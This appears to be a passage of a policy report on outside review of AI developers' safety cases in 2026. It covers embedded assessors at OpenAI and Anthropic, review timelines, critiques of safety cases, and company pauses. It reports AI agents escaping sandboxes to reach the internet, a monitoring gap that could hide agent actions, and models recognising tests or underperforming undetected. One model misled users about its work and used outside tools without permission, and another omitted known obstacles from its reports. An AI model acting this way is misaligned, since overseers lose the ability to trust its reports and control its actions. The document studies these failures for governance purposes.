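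Outside reviewers may get little time. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Developers have the same problem, because they also need AI to read evidence about AI. Reviewers could reduce it by asking the developer for fewer, better-chosen records, but then they would depend on the developer to choose them.

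### The assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to its models and staff. The argument for embedded assessors is strongest for internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and assessors cannot learn about those procedures from the model alone.

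In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these agreements with the arrangement Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
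| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records | Public reporting is the programme's stated aim |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a few models, selected tests, safety case documents | Public report on released models only; full findings to the board committee |
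| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Public, without prior approval |

OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, though not simply because it is unflattering. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, but can propose others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation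 with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has legitimate reasons for caution, since each extra person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk justifies giving assessors company laptops and secure rooms, as Anthropic has done, but it is a weak reason for choosing which employees they may meet.

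Contact with staff matters because employees know about problems that nobody has written down, such as a dismissed alert. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they will probably make other employees careful about what they tell an assessor. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it keep a true but unwelcome remark out of the report, although Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

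#### Disputes, conflicts of interest and the power to stop

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, has published the fullest terms for an outside assessment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise a concern with the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

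OpenAI vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. Goodfire appears less independent. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and says its assignment looks like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a reviewer of a safety case should treat its findings as the developer's own evidence.

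Nothing in Transluce's terms allows it to delay or stop the use of a model, and OpenAI describes the other three engagements as assessments, with no role in approval. Outside reviewers who cannot block a model can normally publish their findings instead. Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, even though publication would matter most for them. If it found that staff were using an unreleased model on the basis of a bad test, the public would not learn of it from Transluce.

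The board committee receives the outside reviewer's unredacted findings. This is the most valuable term in the agreement because it takes the evidence past management to people who can demand an answer. OpenAI could make it a real check by requiring the committee to reply in writing before the model's use expands.

thezvi also objects that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For internal use, that would include whether an accepted safety case existed on the day staff started. Transluce can see safety case documentation, so it could perhaps find out, but its task is to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

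### Anthropic's embedded assessors

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what both companies promised. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

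Among Anthropic's assessors, METR is the only one in the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier get less information but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So "evaluator" in a company's announcement could mean a team that reads nearly everything or one that needs permission to publish. Reviewers could clear this up by stating how thorough their check was. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one scheme for this, the four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, an auditing group launched in January 2026.

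Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it less dependent on developers' goodwill, provided the developers are not the donors. A more ordinary danger is that evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years come to share their opinions. Anthropic compares its scheme to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors report to a regulator that can act on what they find. METR reports to the public, and Anthropic can keep using a model that METR has criticised.

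### Governments and the planned standards authority

In June 2026, after a report of a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to block all users who were foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The directive was about customers, and it raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review that evidence. Officials with the power to refuse a safety case may refuse the wrong ones if they can't assess them.

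In November, Australia's government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls at every stage of development. A new regulator would enforce this with the help of the country's AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It makes sense to combine the institute's expertise with the regulator's authority. There is no draft law yet, so it isn't clear whether the rules would cover a model used only inside a laboratory in California.

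A government tester also needs tests that the developer hasn't seen, since the developer could otherwise train for them. MINT Research describes a technique for keeping tests hidden. Google DeepMind researchers write that under this technique "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

The companies have proposed an industry body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Brokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times'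 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning the body themselves.

FINRA is a useful model partly because a government agency oversees it. Without that oversight, a similar authority could still define high-risk internal use, assign reviewers so that companies no longer choose their own, and require every member to wait for the same check, which would weaken the excuse that rivals won't wait. But its members could relax a rule that became expensive, and a company that disliked the rules could leave.

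It would also have to write rules much faster than standards bodies usually do. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a formal American effort to write a framework for frontier AI risk invited participants only in June 2026, and it works by consensus. Consensus is a reasonable way to agree on how to store an agent's logs. But nobody yet knows how to test reliably for a scheming model, so a standard for that would be out of date by the time everyone agreed to it.

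### Whether outside review can keep up

The outside review of Google DeepMind's inability case took three months. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it. A three-month review begun on the first of those days would have ended nearly seven weeks after the announcement. Developers sometimes replace a model within six months, so waiting for such a review could take up half the model's working life.

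METR's reviews were faster, but not fast enough to finish before use began. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after the date of the version it first assessed. The gap was at least 69 days for the section of the February risk report, and at least 50 and 66 days for the two sections of the August report. These intervals include drafting, redaction and waiting for answers, so they overstate the time spent on the reviews themselves.

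The three-month review was also part-time. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in about 78 days of work. A full-time team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, does 30 days of work a week and could in theory finish in under three weeks. The work can't be divided that evenly, because somebody has to read the whole argument. But an embedded team already knows the company's systems and can begin during training, so three weeks seems achievable. The 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its own check of Mythos Preview seems too short for such a review.

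Staged access would make the wait for review tolerable. The safety case for a small pilot can rest on what the model has permission to do, which reviewers can check in a day or two by trying the forbidden actions. They can then do the slower work while the pilot runs, and the developer doesn't widen access until they have finished. Whether this works depends on what happens if the reviewers are late. If the developer can widen access after three weeks without a decision, it gains by answering questions slowly. Keeping access narrow until the reviewers report would let them delay a model's wider use indefinitely, and companies will resist giving outsiders that power. The second rule is better for a model past a research-automation threshold, but the developer would reasonably want a promise that the reviewers have enough staff.

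### What a reviewer should ask to see

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising an assessment around the developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This approach suits a safety case well, and it helps a reviewer with little time, who can focus on trying to disprove the most important claim. Several of the requests below come from METR's questions to Anthropic.

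- The date on which staff first used the model, taken from usage records, and the date on which somebody accepted the case.
- The name of the person who can refuse, what that person would lose by refusing, and the last time they did.
- The exact version, tools and permissions the case covers, with a list of everything staff can change without asking.
- The unredacted case, and the right to say publicly if a redaction hides something important.
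- A list of the evidence that would reverse the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. METR found this missing from Anthropic's pilot report, and a developer that can't produce it may not know which parts of its own argument matter.
- For each test, the claim it was meant to check and the software around the model. OpenAI itself advises evaluators to state the claim, and warns that the surrounding software can change how well an agent performs.
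- Every change to the model since those tests, and any training that rewarded it for how its written reasoning looked.
- Transcripts that the reviewer picks at random, including ones that the developer's software rated harmless, and a note of which analysis an AI did.
- The log of incidents, near misses and alerts that staff dismissed, including those from training and testing.
- The results of planting misconduct for the monitors to find, and permission to plant some more.
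- The internal critics' review or dissent report in full, with the building team's answers.
- Private conversations with employees the reviewer chooses, including at least one who thinks the model isn't ready.
- The findings that would make the developer withdraw the model, in a document that predates the pilot.

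## Whether an adequate case can be made, and what follows if it cannot

Even a reviewer with full access and plenty of time can only judge the case the developer writes. If a model can automate AI research, its developer can mostly no longer argue that it is incapable of causing serious harm, and the argument that it is aligned depends on tests it may recognise as tests. An honest reviewer might therefore reject every case for wide internal use that anyone could write in the next few years. People who work on AI safety disagree about how likely that is and whether an inadequate case is still worth writing.

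### Greenblatt's argument that companies will not manage it

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrives within about four years. A high-assurance safety case is a structured, auditable argument that an AI system poses very little risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In that scenario, he estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would make such a case before deploying the AI.

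Greenblatt's technical reasons concern theft and scheming. A company would have to protect its model weights against the most capable states in the world, and he thinks no company is likely to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its own research. It would also have to show that its AI is not scheming. He expects other kinds of misalignment to be easier to handle, but he doubts that known methods could produce enough evidence to rule out scheming, or that other strategies would reduce the risk enough in the time available. He also noted that no company's policy guaranteed such a case, and he doubted that a company that failed to make one would stop without outside pressure.

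Greenblatt also dislikes the exercise itself. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his view that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because it gives them the job of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they focus on collecting evidence. He wants people in AI safety to stop planning as though companies will make high-assurance cases, or would act very differently if they couldn't. Some researchers further conclude that the field should work mainly on safeguards easy enough for a company in a hurry to adopt.

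Events in 2026 mostly fit his technical argument. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, which OpenAI then closed. Staff at METR and Redwood Research had attacked OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year, and the two organizations published their results on 22 October. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Containing an agent that starts inside the company differs from keeping foreign spies out, though the two problems overlap when a spy recruits an employee.

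The evidence on scheming is also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and lets it attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade them. Even so, Astra's perfect score is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears, because a model that can recognise a trap and hide its intentions would get that score whether or not it was scheming.

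Greenblatt's doubt that companies would pause without outside pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI has paused twice, but only after its agents had reached systems outside the company, and by then it faced a lawsuit from Florida and close attention from lawmakers. His main forecast is also untested, because the AI he described doesn't exist yet. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, meets the company's High threshold for self-improvement, but that level corresponds to a good research assistant.

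### What a weaker case is good for

Most defenders of safety cases want something less ambitious. Buhl and colleagues value a case that covers the whole system and can adapt as models change. Lucas Texeira and colleagues call safety cases "boundary objects", documents that researchers, engineers and policymakers can all work on together. Greenblatt grants that cases with a less conservative threshold might change how companies behave, but thinks the effect is fairly small, especially at less responsible companies.

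The published cases support both sides. Google DeepMind's inability case was weak, but because the company had written it down, outside reviewers could see how much it relied on human oversight that nobody had described. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report. Reviewers could not have found either problem in a list of test scores. But as far as the public record shows, neither discovery changed what staff were allowed to do with the models, which is consistent with Greenblatt's prediction that the effect would be small.

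His worry about motive also deserves weight. After the September pause OpenAI said, according to The Tribune, that it had found no way to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That may well be true, and it is mildly reassuring that the monitors could see the escapes. But "trivially" excludes routes that take some effort, and these agents are good at hard problems. Someone using the same results to argue that the environment was unsafe would have begun with the escapes. The best remedy is probably to pay someone to make that argument, as OpenAI intends with its dissent reports.

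### The York critique

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out most of what engineers in those industries do. That success is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if AI researchers don't use those engineers' methods.

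Feakins and colleagues use an aircraft engine as their central example. It is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. AI safety cases, by contrast, rest mostly on the tests. Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how the cases are constructed. One published case claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and presents evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. An influential paper recommends pairing each safety case with a "risk case" that argues the opposite. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined that method and rejected it, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases.

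They call the result of bad practice "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. They read Greenblatt's criticism as a complaint about paper safety, and reply that a proper case collects evidence about hazards from the start of development. On that view, Greenblatt is recommending what a safety case was always supposed to be.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support Feakins and colleagues' point about timing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another model reached the internet during training, so a safety case that only justified deployment would have covered neither. Feakins and colleagues also reject a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker systems. They think culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. For example, OpenAI staff let the July test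 continue after an alert, and better alignment tests would not have changed that decision.

OpenAI has since begun writing cases for training runs, but it reviews each stage separately. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because splitting the process up hides how one stage affects another. Some separation makes sense, since a model's permissions change when staff begin to use it. A developer could meet both concerns by keeping one document, adding to it at each stage, and requiring each addition to answer the doubts left open by the last.

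The York critique does not answer Greenblatt's main objection. An engine can't recognize a bird-strike test or try to pass it, but a scheming model or a thief would adapt to the safeguards the developer described. Engineers have only begun to extend safety cases to deliberate attacks, and Feakins and colleagues themselves cite work on how hard it is in practice to move from safety cases to security cases. Better engineering practice could have prevented some of the incidents of 2026, but it would not by itself show that a capable model isn't scheming.

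Whether a developer can make an adequate case depends on what the case claims. A developer can probably make one today for letting thirty researchers use a new model that cannot publish anything, merge code or touch training data, provided that outsiders have tried and failed to break those restrictions. It cannot make one for giving the same model wide access to the company's research, if "adequate" means showing that the yearly chance of mass death is no higher than roughly 1 in 10,000. Any developer with a model past a research-automation threshold should expect its case for wide use to fail, and should decide beforehand what it will do if that happens.

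### What a company can do when the case fails

The strictest response is not to use the model until a case succeeds. A failed case means nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable, and most of the people who would bear that risk have no say. Withholding the model also gives staff who want it a reason to support safety work. In practice, companies tend to withhold a model only partially or briefly. Work moves to a similar model that the decision doesn't cover, as much of OpenAI's did in August, and the weights can still be stolen. An unused model also produces little new evidence, so a company that wants to end a pause may have only its repairs to justify doing so.

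When a safety case fails, the best response is usually to narrow the use until the case holds. The developer removes internet access or permission to merge code, and claims only that the restricted use is safe, which reviewers can check quickly. OpenAI did something similar in October, when it resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Restrictions fail when they have holes nobody has found. They also fail gradually, because they get in the way of work and staff ask for reasonable exceptions. The developer should count the exceptions and write a new case after a fixed number.

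Some companies will use a model even if they cannot make an adequate safety case for it. An honest company would lower its standard openly, publish the remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk. The public would then learn what the company knows, which it would not if staff stretched a weak argument until it seemed to pass. But disclosure restrains a company only if somebody can act on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the last one and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed both facts and released the model. A company that does this with every model can lower its standards a little each time without hiding anything.

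The argument from rivals has a respectable version. If a careless developer is about to build the same kind of model, a careful one that stops may simply let the careless one get there first. But the careful company's own risk does not replace its rival's. Suppose, with invented and independent figures, that its use carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries 5%. If both go ahead, the combined chance is:

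1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

If the careful company stops, the total risk is the rival's 5%. Going ahead lowers the total only if it cuts the rival's risk below about 3.1%. That could happen if the careful company used its model to develop safety methods that the rival adopted, or if stopping would make the rival hurry and take more risks. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to go ahead should have to explain which of these it expects and why, though usually it can point only to how fast they are moving.

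Finally, the developer can tell the government that its case has failed. Only a government can make rivals stop as well, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. In thezvi's view, that problem disappears if they act in response to a law or a lawsuit. But officials may be unable to act usefully on the information. California receives summaries of companies' assessments but has no power to approve or reject a model's internal use. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, arguing that developers had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Such an order could stop a company, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether thirty researchers may use a model under restrictions.

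### What the companies promised and what they did

In February 2026, before the year's main incidents, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, because a company that is well ahead can wait with less risk of being overtaken. But a developer can measure its lead only against what it knows of other companies' models, and it knows least about the ones they use internally.

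OpenAI still has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed the clause to growing competitive pressure. The trigger is at least a public release, so outsiders could check whether it had happened, and a rumour about a rival's internal model would not be enough. Google has no explicit clause of this kind for its AI research levels, where sabotage is the main concern.

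OpenAI acted more cautiously in 2026 than its clause required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The table compares the company's halts with its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | What stopped | How long | Stated condition for going ahead | Effect on internal use |
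|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Harder research environments, tested by attack, and wider monitoring | Some research jobs that ran code or used tools also stopped |
| Hold on the largest planned run | One reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | In August, more evidence of alignment and tested safeguards; in September, new safety and security requirements in place | None stated |
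| Pause after a model in training reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacks by teams of agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Stopped for the length of the pause |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Permanent for that version | Better honesty and respect for limits in later models | None announced |

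OpenAI's condition for the largest run changed between announcements. On 18 August it said that, before going ahead, it would use smaller runs to assess how its models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September it said that it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It may also have met the alignment condition, since it published good test results for Astra that day, but the large runs it had held back were for future versions of the model.

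Three days before it restarted training in October, OpenAI called for safety documentation before such runs continue. But it published its grounds for the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, so outsiders could not question them beforehand. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood Research found, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

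Both pauses were long enough to repair a network and test the repairs by attacking them, but too short for much new alignment research. They show that OpenAI will stop for a fault it knows how to fix, which is more than many people expected. Greenblatt's argument concerns a fault that nobody knows how to fix, and no developer has yet had to decide in public whether to stop for one.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it told Axios that, to strengthen safety, it had delayed a stage of pre-training, when a model first learns from a mass of text. It had also suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for pausing parts of its work after dropping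 a promise to pause, but nobody can tell from its policy what would make it do so again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the difference between release and use

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs on its own and was less "lazy". But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

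OpenAI's November post mentioned this decision alongside its training pauses, but the decision was about customers. thezvi quotes the Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused the week before, so the September pause probably didn't take it out of use. OpenAI also hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. Neither Digital Trends nor thezvi mentions any ban on internal use. Some staff had been testing the model, and others may well have kept using it for work, but the public OpenAI statements quoted in these accounts don't establish whether they did.

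AI agents that falsely report finishing a task, or that use outside services without permission, are more dangerous inside the company that develops them than outside it. A customer will probably notice that an assistant hasn't formatted a spreadsheet as it claimed, but a researcher may put the reported result of a safety test the agent never ran into a safety case. An agent that uses outside services without permission can also do more damage from a research cluster than from a customer's laptop.

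Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had listed "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its safeguards for Astra and similar models, so GPT-6.1 Astra should have had to pass that evaluation before staff used it for work. If it passed, OpenAI sets a lower bar for internal use than for release to customers, at least on honesty and scope. If it failed, the process worked, and OpenAI could have earned some credit by announcing it.

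OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. thezvi reports that it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one in GPT-6.1 but milder. OpenAI described the model as its first "externally released" one at the High threshold for self-improvement, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached that level earlier.

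Developers may soon keep more of their models internal. Exame, relaying Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal does not eliminate its risks. If a company has a strict rule for release and a loose one for internal use, models that fail the strict rule will be used inside the company, by the people who can give them the most access.

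### What a rule should fix in advance

A rule on internal use should set out in advance who decides whether a model may be used, what staff may do in the meantime, and what would let use begin or resume. Similarly, when a public swimming pool closes because its water failed a test, anyone can look up the reading that will reopen it, and the manager does not choose that reading under pressure from waiting swimmers.

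The rule should name the person or committee that can refuse, and it should make stopping easier than restarting. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert is a good model for stopping, because the default is to pause if the alert isn't cleared in time. Restarting should require more people to agree than stopping does. OpenAI's training guidelines already give several senior leaders a veto. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the veto isn't held at only one level of management. The board committee matters most after an incident, because its members don't need the model for their own projects. An outside evaluator should also check the repairs before a restart.

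While a case is pending, staff should be able to do only what the last accepted case allows. Sean Heelan, a critic quoted by thezvi, describes a different default at OpenAI, in which its reinforcement learning "must" happen and the company will try to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan thinks training should proceed only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and the company paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. That distinction is sensible and favours refusal for a model past a research-automation threshold, because nobody can yet put a limit on what such a model might do.

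The rule also has to specify which models a refusal covers. Further training of GPT-6.1 Astra's base model could produce a successor that has the same tendency to mislead under a new name. A successor built on a rejected model should need its own case that addresses every doubt that led to the rejection. The same should apply to a sister model that staff turn to when they lose access to the rejected one.

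Conditions for restarting should address the cause of the failure and include a way to test whether they have been met. Ruling out only the routes that agents could "trivially exploit" lets the company decide what is trivial. A better condition would be that outside testers make 300 independent attempts to reach the internet and all of them fail. That would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. The developer may need a far lower rate, and tests using known methods prove little about new ones, but everyone would know what the company had shown. The company should also publish the results before it restarts, even if only by a day or two.

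thezvi suggests treating a model's attempt to break out as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. A rule should adopt this, because otherwise better monitoring could make a badly behaved model look safe enough to approve.

Some failures will have no fix. If a model deceives its users and nobody knows why, neither an 11-day pause nor a three-month one will change that. For these cases the rule could permit a short list of outcomes, such as retraining the model, limiting it to narrow uses that are safe even if it is misaligned, or retiring it. The rule could also require the company to notify the government if a refusal lasts longer than a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, since by then the company is likely to be under pressure to give in, and officials may need to deal with its rivals.

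If the company insists on an exception for rivals' conduct, it should write the exception into the rule before it has a particular rival in mind. The exception should name the kind of evidence that would trigger it, require someone outside the company to confirm that evidence, and expire after a month unless the board renews it. The company would also have to explain how its own use would make the rival's use less dangerous.
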